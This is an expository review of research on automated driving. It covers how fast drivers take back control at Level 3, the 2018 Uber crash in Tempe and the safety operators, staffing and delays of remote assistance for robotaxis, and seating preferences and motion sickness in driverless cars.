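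Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, define takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually count a steering-wheel turn of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed by more than 10 per cent, which excludes a hand brushing the wheel. The time budget is how long the car allows, for example the time until it would reach an obstacle at its present speed. The difference between the two is the time left to act:

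time left to act = time budget − takeover time

A person who uses 3 seconds of a 7-second budget has 4 seconds in which to stop or change lanes.

Takeover time doesn't include the last step, steadying the car, or show whether the driver understands the scene. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) says road research has found that drivers need at least 15 seconds before they watch the road ahead as much as they do in normal manual driving. A driver who brakes after two seconds may still be working out what the traffic is doing long afterwards.

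### Five seconds or seven?

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) tested 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator. The simulated car drove itself at 120 km/h while they did a visual search task on a tablet. A vehicle ahead then swerved to reveal a crash in their lane, and the car issued a takeover request with either 5 or 7 seconds left before impact. The middle lane was free. The researchers excluded four people who had already been paying attention to the scene, leaving 15 in the 5-second group and 13 in the 7-second group. Another 13 people drove the same route manually, with no warning sound.

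| | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.1 s | 3.1 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.3 s | 3.7 s |
| Average peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration when driving manually | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

People given 7 seconds to take over waited longer before acting than people given 5, but still had more time left for the manoeuvre. After automated driving, even those with 7 seconds braked and swerved with higher acceleration than manual drivers with 5, which means their tyres were closer to losing grip. Only a minority of those who changed lanes looked over their shoulder first, so the others could have hit a car in their blind spot. Three people given 5 seconds either stopped completely without needing to or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

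Gold and colleagues conclude that people with less time respond faster but generally worse. The evidence that they respond worse is mixed, because the difference in peak acceleration between the two time budgets was not statistically significant. The contrast with manual driving is clearer, although it depends on only 13 manual drivers. A short takeover time is not a good result in itself, since people may respond quickly because they are already in trouble.

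### When nothing is urgent

Many takeovers are routine, such as when a car is about to leave the motorway. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) describes a simulator study in which 26 people either read a newspaper or monitored the car until it asked them to drive. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). People who were reading took longer, and their times varied more. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, reports that having no time pressure added a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds, depending on the task.

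Someone with no reason to hurry may finish a sentence and fold the newspaper before taking over, so a slow takeover of this kind doesn't indicate poor ability. The researchers warned that a 7-second deadline, which some emergency experiments used, could make people swerve or brake harshly during a routine handover. But people in the simulator got a request to switch every 30 to 45 seconds, so they always knew another was coming. A person half an hour into a film might take even longer.

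People may take back control faster on real roads than in simulators. *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared what appear to be the same 26 simulator drivers with 12 people using Tesla's Autopilot on English motorways. The median takeover time was 4.6 seconds in the simulator and 3.1 on the road, and the longest times were 25.8 and 15.4 seconds.

Realism is only one possible reason for the gap. The Tesla drivers were supervising a Level 2 system and had completed extra driver training. They could also take over by braking or steering, while the simulator drivers had to press a button on a central screen.

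### What slows people down

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest synthesis of takeover times. It combines 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators, and covers Level 2 as well as higher levels of automation. The average takeover time across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, but condition averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown.

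The table shows differences between conditions within the same experiments, which are better evidence of cause than differences between experiments.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s | Six or more |
| Handheld device | +1.33 s | Six or more |
| Visual task with hands free, instead of no task | +0.29 s | Six or more |
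| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | Six or more |
| Eyes closed, instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s | Five or fewer |
| Other traffic, instead of none | +0.49 s | Five or fewer |
| Sound or vibration, instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |

Using a handheld phone delays a takeover much more than using a mounted screen. Moving the arms back to the controls can take longer than noticing and understanding the request, so what drivers are holding may matter more than how absorbing their task is. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not use handheld devices where urgent takeovers are possible. They found no consistent effect of age, perhaps because older drivers compensate for slower reactions by being more cautious.

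People were about a second faster the second time they took over. Most of the 129 studies tested each person under several conditions, so the overall average includes many responses from people who had practised a few minutes earlier. A car owner who gets one takeover request a month will probably respond more like a first-timer. The averages also leave out people who never responded.

Sleepiness is harder to assess because researchers often didn't record it. Closing the eyes added more than a second to takeover time, but this estimate comes from a handful of experiments, and people told to shut their eyes aren't necessarily asleep. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, note that long, uneventful automated drives make people sleepier and less ready to drive. They added a peppermint scent to the audible request, but technical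 problems left only 33 usable takeovers, too few to show whether it helped.

### Why averages mislead

Takeover times have a long tail, because nobody can respond much faster than the average but some people respond much more slowly. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, is a reasonable approximation. If the median takeover time is m and the time budget is B, the share of people who take longer than the budget is

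1 − Φ(ln(B/m)/s),

where s is the spread, the standard deviation of the logarithm, and Φ is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below a given value.

With an illustrative spread of 0.5, about two-thirds of people take between 0.6 and 1.65 times the median. If the median is 2.5 seconds, 2 per cent of people take longer than a 7-second budget allows. If it is 5 seconds, 25 per cent do. The overall average is then 5.7 seconds, so a designer who compared only the average with the budget would think there was more than a second to spare.

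Even these shares are too optimistic if there is an obstacle ahead, because a person who touches the brake after 6.9 seconds is within the 7-second budget but will still crash. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 253 metres in 7 seconds. Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared takes about 82 of those metres, so the driver has to start braking within 4.7 seconds to stop in time. The table is based on the same assumed numbers and on the car holding its speed until the driver brakes.

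| Time budget at 130 km/h | Distance | Median takeover time | Miss the budget | Brake too late to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 s | 253 m | 2.5 s | 2% | 10% |
| 7 s | 253 m | 5 s | 25% | 54% |
| 10 s | 361 m | 2.5 s | 0.3% | 1% |
| 10 s | 361 m | 5 s | 8% | 19% |

A spread of 0.5 is plausible but fairly wide. The averages and standard deviations that Liang and colleagues list for individual experiments correspond to spreads of about 0.26 to 0.56. With a spread of 0.3, the shares missing a 7-second budget would fall from 2 to 0.03 per cent and from 25 to 13 per cent. The experiments mostly involved urgent takeovers by people who knew they were in a study, so they may understate how much owners vary. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to estimate crash risk or set a safe time budget.

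### How much notice is enough?

Researchers disagree about how much time drivers should get to take over. Those cited in Liang and colleagues' review suggest anything from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because they want different things from a takeover. In one study that tested times from 3 to 60 seconds, the researchers judged 10 seconds acceptable for a safe and efficient takeover. In another, older people preferred 45 seconds over 15.

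Liang and colleagues hypothesize that takeover quality rises with the time budget and then slowly declines, because people may treat a very early request as a false alarm. They recommend experiments to measure this relationship. The decline also depends on counting comfort and efficiency as part of quality. A request that comes a minute early may be annoying without making a crash more likely.

They also estimate how much spare time people need by subtracting takeover times from the time budgets that researchers recommended. The average buffer is 6 seconds, on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. But in six of the 11 studies they list, the recommended budget was the longest one tested, and two other studies tested only one budget. The 6-second buffer therefore depends heavily on which budgets researchers tested.

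Their preferred solution is an adaptive time budget, in which the car predicts how long this particular driver will need and adds a buffer. It might allow more time for someone holding a laptop in heavy traffic than for someone watching an empty road. This could work well for a motorway exit or a tunnel that is already on the car's map, but the car can't give 10 seconds' notice of a crashed lorry that its sensors have only just detected.

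The car can give the person some extra time by slowing down as it issues the request. If it brakes gently from 130 km/h, at 2 metres per second squared, it takes 9.5 seconds instead of 7 to reach an obstacle 253 metres away, and arrives at 62 km/h if the person does nothing. Many experiments measure the time budget as if the car kept its speed, which makes the person's response seem to matter more than it would in a car that brakes for itself.

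### What the international rules require

UN Regulation 157 sets rules for automated lane keeping systems, the regulatory name for this kind of Level 3 system. It allows them only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited and opposing traffic is physically separated. After a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, the car keeps driving while it waits for the person to respond. If they don't, it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, a fallback meant to bring it to a stop.

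The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. An amendment adopted in 2022 allows up to 130 km/h, but only if the car can change lanes during the fallback manoeuvre. This condition makes sense because a car that stops in a fast lane is an obstacle that other drivers and their automated systems may fail to avoid.

A late response need not cause a crash if the car has a good fallback. On the assumed numbers above, with a median takeover time of 5 seconds, 8 per cent of people would miss a 10-second budget, which is the notice that Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot gave. If the car can still detect its surroundings and steer, it might just bring those people to a stop. They are in real danger if the fault that triggered the request has also impaired the car's ability to stop safely. The safety of a Level 3 car therefore depends on how often it requests a takeover when it can't stop safely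 by itself, which takeover experiments don't measure.

### Which mode is the car in?

Requests can also confuse people about who is driving. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, put 16 people in a modified Volvo on a highway in Gothenburg. They could drive manually, use a Level 2 system or, on some stretches, use what seemed to be a Level 3 system but was actually a hidden driver in the back seat. The trip took about 45 minutes, with around eight minutes of Level 3 driving and four takeover requests in each direction.

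| What people did | Occasions | People |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to switch on Level 3 where it was unavailable | 19 | 4 or 15 |
| Kept their hands on the wheel at Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Took their hands off the wheel at Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Switched Level 2 off by accident | 6 | 3 |
| Were unsure of the mode after a takeover request | 3 | 3 |

According to the paper's text, four people made the 19 attempts, but its table of results lists 15. A failed attempt is fairly harmless if the person realises that it failed, and holding the wheel at Level 3 is fairly harmless too. People who took their hands off the wheel at Level 2 broke this car's rules, perhaps out of habit from Level 3, although some seemed to be testing the system.

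Confusion after a takeover may be more dangerous. Two of the three confused drivers expected the car to return to Level 2, which they had been using, but it switched to manual driving. A driver who makes that mistake may think the car is steering when nobody is. All three were confused after their first takeover request, so a little practice may solve the problem.

Kim and colleagues think better displays can help but can't fully compensate for a confusing set of modes. They recommend that the car always make the same transition after a takeover, whatever mode came before. Their experiment had no comparison group using a car with fewer modes and didn't test whether the confusion led to worse driving, so it doesn't answer the question in the paper's title. They do cite work by Anna Feldhütter and colleagues, who found more mode errors when people switched between Levels 2 and 3 than when they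 had only Level 2.

### How driving assessors use Level 3

Bazilinskyy and colleagues studied eight professionals who train Dutch driving examiners to learn what good use of a Level 3 system looks like. Each sat in the back of a Renault Espace with a mock steering wheel and a live view of the road, while a hidden driver imitated a Level 3 system in traffic jams. They could look away from the road, but had to respond to takeover requests and say what they were thinking.

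The drivers received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests to take over. Four of the urgent requests had escalated from non-urgent ones. The drivers also took over 43 times without a request, often because the car was leaving a large gap or holding up other traffic. Most kept checking the road and mirrors while the system was on, and one said that "hands-off, brain-off" didn't work for them.

When asked to take back control, the assessors checked all round the car and looked for the cause. Several were puzzled when they couldn't find one. A message such as "roadworks ahead" or "sensor fault" would save the driver that search and help them decide whether to look for a hazard or carry on driving.

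The assessors may have paid unusually close attention because of their jobs, as some acknowledged. Talking continuously about driving, with an experimenter in the next seat, would also have made it hard to get absorbed in a film. Bazilinskyy and colleagues therefore present the assessors' behaviour as a standard for driving tests rather than a prediction of what owners will do. They propose testing whether candidates check their surroundings, look for the reason for a request and confirm whether they or the car is driving. But a Dutch driving test lasts about 30 minutes, which is too short to show how someone behaves after an hour with nothing to do.

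The standard is also somewhat odd, because if the ideal Level 3 user watches the road throughout, the system offers them little that a hands-free Level 2 system doesn't.

### Why Mercedes-Benz and BMW withdrew Level 3

In early 2026, BMW and Mercedes-Benz dropped Level 3 from their updated flagship models. BMW cited limited customer benefit and low demand, and Mercedes-Benz removed its system for lack of interest, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. BMW's system cost €6,000 and worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h, compared with 95 km/h for Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot.

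The systems were also expensive to build, partly because they needed lidar, which measures distance with laser light. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* reports that BMW charges €1,450 for an iX3 package that includes hands-free Level 2 driving at up to 130 km/h. That is about a quarter of the price for a system that works at ordinary motorway speeds, but the driver has to keep watching the road.

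These reasons do not include drivers taking over badly. Bazilinskyy and colleagues do think human factors contributed, through frequent takeover requests and the difficulty of keeping drivers suitably engaged. Frequent requests would make the system less useful for reading or working. But the price and the speed limits could explain weak sales by themselves, and the withdrawal doesn't show that owners couldn't resume driving safely.

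Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that at least some manufacturers that paused Level 3 describe the pause as temporary and plan either to bring it back or to go straight to Level 4. General Motors still plans an eyes-off system for 2028, and Level 3 cars are already on the road in parts of China.

### Is Level 3 worth having?

The best reason to want Level 3 is that people can do the job it gives them, which is to respond to a takeover request. Answering an alarm is much easier than watching for a failure that may never come. A request also makes it clear that the driver must act. In the Volvo test-track experiments, some drivers hit an object in plain sight because they were waiting for the car to act. In later Swedish research with a system that issued requests, people who had taken control clearly understood that they had to deal with the object.

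Critics can reply that Level 3 only shifts the problem from supervising the car to taking over from it. The person has to stay awake and within reach of the controls, and may have to stop reading an email and handle an emergency within a few seconds. If the car can stop safely whenever they fail to respond, it is already close to Level 4, and its maker might as well develop it to that level. If it can't, the response times of the slowest few per cent of people matter more for safety than the average.

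This argument depends heavily on speed. In a traffic jam at 60 km/h, a car needs about 17 metres to stop under hard braking, and it must see 167 metres ahead to give the driver 10 seconds' notice. At 130 km/h those distances are 82 and 361 metres, and stopping in the lane is far more dangerous. Level 3 is therefore easiest to justify in slow traffic, but BMW found that too few customers wanted to pay for it there.

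## Can trained operators supervise better than ordinary drivers?

Companies that develop self-driving cars pay people to supervise the cars, either from the driver's seat of a test car or from a desk hundreds of miles away. There is little direct evidence that these operators supervise better than car owners, though one might expect them to because, unlike car owners, they have training, rules and managers. In the best-documented failure, a fatal crash in 2018, the operator had completed three weeks of training and was streaming a television show at the time.

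### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system was following a test route in Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph (72 km/h), with one operator in the driver's seat. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car hit and killed her. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

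| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Had not detected Herzberg | Looked down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detected her, classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switched between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", predicted no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Planned to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision, held off braking for a second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
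| 0.2 | Sounded an alert, planned to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Still travelling at 39 mph | Began to steer |

The operator had put her phone in the console, and it streamed the show for the whole trip. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records show no input. She was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road.

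The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start braking. That estimate may be slightly low, because it appears to subtract the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, and a braking car travels only half as far in that time as it would at constant speed.

The software never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian. Whenever her classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second pause before braking to stop false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, which was no longer possible.

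Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's path and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Without it, the operator had to intervene in an emergency, but the car did not warn her until 0.2 seconds before impact.

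### From two operators to one

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. After introducing a tablet that made note-taking simpler, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB found that Uber's change removed a safeguard and gave the remaining operator a task that required looking away from the road.

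A second person might have seen Herzberg, but would have had to warn the operator in time for her to brake. Their presence might have helped more by discouraging the operator from streaming television at work.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in each car again, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and required a break after two hours. A new camera system sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second pause, and changed the software to account for people crossing anywhere. Because Uber made so many changes at once and tested at such low speeds, later testing could not show which changes mattered.

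### Which safeguards help?

Selection and training did not prevent the Tempe crash. The operator had no reportable crashes in the previous ten years, and Uber's closed-course training included dummies that simulated jaywalking pedestrians. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode and had received a performance award.

Shorter shifts would not have helped her either. She had been driving for about 45 minutes, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. Breaks may well help tired operators, but people in Mackworth's clock test were already missing more signals after half an hour.

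The camera alert suits this lapse better because it would have sounded during the 26.5-second look. Uber already had cameras facing its operators in 2018, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine. Most checks followed a report of a possible violation, so the 18 cases don't show how common phone use was. Private drivers get alerts too, and some learn to satisfy the sensor while doing something else, but an employer can also watch the video and dismiss the operator.

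How much a second operator helps depends on how often both people lapse at the same time. If each misses one hazard in ten and their lapses are independent, together they miss one in a hundred. If the second person misses half of the hazards that the first one misses, perhaps because they are talking to each other, together they miss one in twenty.

Few driving studies have examined pairs of operators, and the evidence from aviation is discouraging. In a flight-simulator experiment published in 2001, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found that professional two-pilot crews were still prone to errors from relying on automation, much like pilots flying alone. Training the pilots about these errors made no measurable difference. But those pilots were trying to do the job, while the operator in Tempe was not, and a colleague could have challenged the operator.

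Uber's earlier record is a little more encouraging. Its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and they struck something in only two. This may be because operators caught most dangerous failures or because there were few to catch.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

In remote assistance, a person answers the car's questions or suggests a path while the car drives. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance. A remote assistant is more like a standby than a supervisor and, like a standby, gets no request when the car fails silently.

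In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. In its published reply, Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), the driverless-truck company Aurora says its staff can only advise the vehicle. Waymo describes a similar arrangement, in which the car can reject advice and usually resolves the situation before an agent answers. Waymo also has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had used it only in training when it replied. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort, at up to 10 mph.

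Koopman's *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) argues that all robotaxis in effect have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the car and its assistant are safe together. An incident in Austin, Texas, supports the second point. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on 12 January a Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus and asked an agent in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car did not reject the answer and drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The findings are preliminary and don't explain the agent's mistake.

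### What a remote operator lacks

A driver feels the car brake or skid, can turn their head to look around, and knows what happened a moment ago. A remote operator works from screens and usually joins after the problem has started. Zoox shows its staff what the car detects and plans to do, which should help, but the companies didn't say in their replies how often agents give wrong answers.

The video also reaches remote operators late. The table shows the one-way delays given in the companies' replies and in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

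| Company | Typical one-way delay |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms |
| Waymo, American centres | 150 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |

May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds and Zoox's was 333. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

Markey's office cites a 2019 study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. A signal takes about that long to travel from a Waymo car to the company's American centres and back. In that time, a car travels 4 metres at 30 mph, or 1.3 metres at Tesla's 10 mph limit.

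These delays matter much less for remote assistance. An agent takes seconds to read and answer a question, so an extra tenth of a second of delay when the agent is in the Philippines makes little difference. Understanding the scene is probably the harder problem, since even drivers sitting in the car find it difficult after a takeover request.

### How many cars can one person help?

The workload depends on how often cars call and how long each call takes:

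workload = cars × calls per car-hour × minutes per call ÷ 60

A workload of 1 would keep one person busy all the time. If 20 cars each call once an hour and a call takes 1.5 minutes, the workload is 0.5. One agent would be busy half the time, so half of all calls would wait. Sharing calls among a larger team greatly reduces waiting. The figures below are illustrative and assume that calls arrive at random and vary in length.

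| Agents | Cars | Calls per car-hour | Time busy | Calls that wait | Average wait, all calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 90 s |
| 10 | 200 | 1 | 50% | 4% | Under 1 s |
| 10 | 200 | 1.8 | 90% | 67% | 60 s |
| 10 | 200 | 3 | Overloaded | Nearly all | Keeps growing |

In the last row, 10 calls arrive each minute but the team can finish fewer than seven. After 15 minutes, about 50 cars would be waiting. Calls are most likely to pile up when one event affects many cars, such as a power cut that puts out traffic lights. A car that can wait safely may only block traffic, but one that needs a remote driver to avoid a crash can't wait.

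### How Waymo and Tesla staff the job

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove over four million miles a week (Waymo, 2026). That is about 43 cars per agent. Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three cars but have since relaxed the rule, according to the website Human Progress.

Human Progress takes Waymo's ratio as evidence that its cars handle the vast majority of situations without human input. The ratio rules out continuous remote driving but not frequent requests for help. Waymo's cars drive four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an agent works. If agents spent 70 per cent of their time on one-minute calls, they could answer one call for every eight miles driven. The true rate may be far lower, but all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff step in.

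About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and half in the United States, where a specialist team handles collisions and other complex events. Waymo retrains agents every six months and bans personal devices from the operations floor. The staffing ratio may be out of date because Waymo had grown from six cities to 15 by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

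Working hours vary widely. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's get a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Tesla's typically do 7.5 hours of active work. None of the companies included evidence in its reply that its schedule reduces mistakes.

Tesla started its Austin service in June 2025 with employees in the cars as safety monitors. Elon Musk announced their removal in January 2026, but it was August before tracking data suggested that the whole Austin service was running without them, according to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026). Tesla has remote staff in Austin and Palo Alto but has not disclosed how many.

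In July, Tesla reported 380,000 miles without monitors and "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even if "notable" covered every serious failure, the rule of three would exclude only serious-failure rates above about one per 127,000 miles. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the total passed one million miles by early September.

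That month, Tesla also began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. NHTSA is evaluating the rollout (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout*). Even a well-trained monitor in that car could not steer it out of trouble.

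## How do people want to sit when no one is driving?

In a car with no steering wheel, nobody has to face the road or sit upright. When people imagine such a car, many turn the seats to face each other or lay them flat, at least for long trips with family. In moving cars, people sit up a little more and most prefer to face forward. The moving cars in these studies were mostly slow and the rides short, so the results give little evidence of how people would sit on a commute they had made many times.

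### Arranging the seats of an imaginary car

In a 2017 study, Jorlöv, Bohman and Larsson asked 52 people in Sweden to arrange four chairs as the seats of a highly automated car. For a short drive alone, people wanted to recline but saw no reason to turn the seat. For a long drive with company, they favoured a "living room" layout, with the front seats turned 90 to 180 degrees. Some chose not to turn the seats all the way around so that the person in the driver's place could still take control.

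In *Occupant Activities and Sitting Positions in Automated Vehicles in China and Sweden*, Östling and Larsson describe a repeat of the exercise with 100 visitors to a Shanghai shopping mall, who imagined a car that needed only a destination from them.

| Layout | Ride to work or school | Weekend trip with family | Family holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seats forward | 56% | 32% | 29% |
| Two rows face to face | 16% | 27% | 30% |
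| All seats turned inward | 4% | 15% | 20% |
| Front seats turned slightly inward | 5% | 8% | 3% |
| Seats merged into beds | 4% | 2% | 8% |
| Other | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Who people travel with may affect their seating preference more than how far they travel. People were more likely to choose facing seats on longer trips, but those were also the trips with family. The share choosing forward-facing seats barely changed between the weekend and holiday trips, which differed mainly in length.

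The Swedish researchers had suggested that people in very large cities might want to work in the car. For the trip to work or school, 20 per cent of participants in Shanghai mentioned working, while 35 per cent mentioned relaxing and 35 per cent playing on their phones. For the holiday trip, 52 per cent mentioned relaxing and 40 per cent watching films. Participants, who did not have to pay for what they requested, also asked for a freezer, a coffee maker and a karaoke machine.

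People have expressed more conservative preferences in online surveys. In 2019 Koppel and colleagues asked 552 people, mostly in Australia, Lebanon, Spain and Sweden, to choose among five layouts for seven imagined trips. Forward-facing seats were the most popular layout for every trip, with 40 to 76 per cent of the choices. More than half of the participants also chose the usual driver's seat, whoever else was in the car. In a later survey of 730 people, 74 per cent chose the conventional layout for riding alone, and 13 per cent chose rows that face each other. People who had been motion sick before were more likely to want forward-facing seats on a trip with their partner.

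The method probably explains part of the difference between the surveys and the chair exercises. Östling and Larsson used a bare set of chairs because it is supposed to stimulate the imagination. But people given a movable chair may feel they ought to move it, while survey respondents can pick the familiar drawing without much thought.

In another experiment, 16 pairs of people who knew each other sat in a parked car with both front seats facing backward. The researchers turned the seats inward by 0, 10 or 20 degrees. Among the shorter participants, 92 per cent preferred 20 degrees for watching a tablet and 75 per cent preferred it for talking. Taller participants were more divided, and at 20 degrees their legs often got in each other's way. Turning the seats did not change how long people made eye contact, so a better view of their companion is probably not why the shorter participants preferred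 20 degrees.

### Reclining in a moving car

*Drivers' overall comfort experiences of reclined positions in a passenger car* (Makris, Muthumani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people still want to recline once the car moves. Before setting off, 29 drivers adjusted the seat to a comfortable upright position and then to a comfortable reclined one, as if for two or three hours on a motorway. The car then drove itself round a test track at up to 30 km/h, with the driver spending eight minutes in each position. The drivers knew they would never have to take over in an emergency.

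On average, participants chose a recline angle of 25 degrees for sitting upright and 42 degrees for reclining. After the ride they could change the reclined setting, and the average fell to 38 degrees. In interviews, most said they wanted to watch the traffic and be able to step in. Those happy with their view of the road had reclined to 37 degrees on average, compared with 53 degrees for those unhappy with it.

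The researchers conclude that experiments in stationary seats overestimate how far people want to recline. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. The study did not have people readjust the seat after eight minutes in a parked car, so it cannot show that the car's movement made the difference. The head restraint was not adjustable, and people reported more discomfort in the head and upper back when reclined, which is a reason to sit up regardless of traffic. People also made their first choice starting from the seat's maximum recline of 65 degrees, and someone who raises the seat back until it feels comfortable may stop sooner than they would on a second try.

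The change was also small, at 4 of the 17 degrees by which drivers had reclined, so they still wanted to lean back much further than when driving. Taller people reclined further, but height accounted for only about 15 per cent of the variation in reclined angles.

Reclining felt less safe and less natural to drivers, but they rated the car's reliability and their own comfort and relaxation about the same in both positions. One driver said, "I want to see the road because I don't trust the technology." Others expected to trust the car more after many rides, and a few found it easier to relax lying back because there was nothing they could do. Almost nobody wanted to recline in city traffic, but most could imagine doing so on a motorway.

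*Comparisons between upright and reclined seating positions in autonomous vehicles* (2022) found no significant difference in comfort or trust between the two positions among 37 people in a simulator, though they faced no risk of injury from a crash.

### Sitting opposite a stranger

Anderson, Klauer and colleagues (2026) tested face-to-face seating on a test track in Virginia for *Considerations for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems*, which NHTSA published that August. They told 42 participants that they were trying out a ride-hailing app. The participants rode in pairs of strangers, with a researcher who posed as a third passenger. Each pair took a car with a human driver, a driverless car with the same layout, and a driverless van with "carriage" seating, in which one row faces forward and the other backward.

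In the van, 60 per cent of people sat facing forward and 40 per cent backward, but afterwards 79 per cent said they would prefer the conventional layout next time. So people are far more willing to ride backward than to choose a vehicle designed that way.

The 40 per cent is partly a result of pairing strangers. Going by the study's percentages, the two strangers sat on opposite benches in 15 of the 21 rides. If people had chosen their benches independently, about 10 pairs would have done so. Avoiding a stranger may therefore matter more to some riders than facing forward. But the person who got in first, with the whole van free, sat backward about as often as the person who got in second, so some people evidently didn't mind riding backward.

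An earlier shuttle experiment from the same institute also found that riding with others affects where people sit. In the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Highly Automated Ridesharing* (2024), 30 people rode in groups of three. At least one person sat backward on every ride, even though each bench had three seats and the whole group could have faced forward. People who rode alone in a previous study were less likely to choose the backward bench.

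The conditions in these experiments favoured backward seats. The 2026 rides lasted five to eight minutes at no more than 20 mph, and the researchers excluded anyone who said they were prone to carsickness. A typical Uber ride takes about 14 minutes, in traffic. But friends or a family might like facing each other more than two strangers did.

### Why facing backward makes people sick

Many people want an automated car so that they can stop watching the road, but carsickness gets worse when they do, as *Objective and subjective responses to motion sickness* points out. *Visually induced motion sickness correlates with on-road car sickness* reports that 46 per cent of passengers get motion sick, while drivers rarely do.

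The usual explanation for motion sickness is sensory conflict: people feel sick when the motion they sense differs from the motion they expect. The inner ear senses each bend and change of speed, while the eyes of someone reading see a page that hardly moves. A tablet may also hide the floor, walls and windows that help a person judge which way is up, according to *Subjective Vertical Conflict Model with Visual Vertical* (2023).

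Anticipating the car's motion reduces the conflict. A driver knows a bend is coming and tilts their head into it, while a passenger tends to sway the other way. Someone facing backward sees the bend only after the car has entered it.

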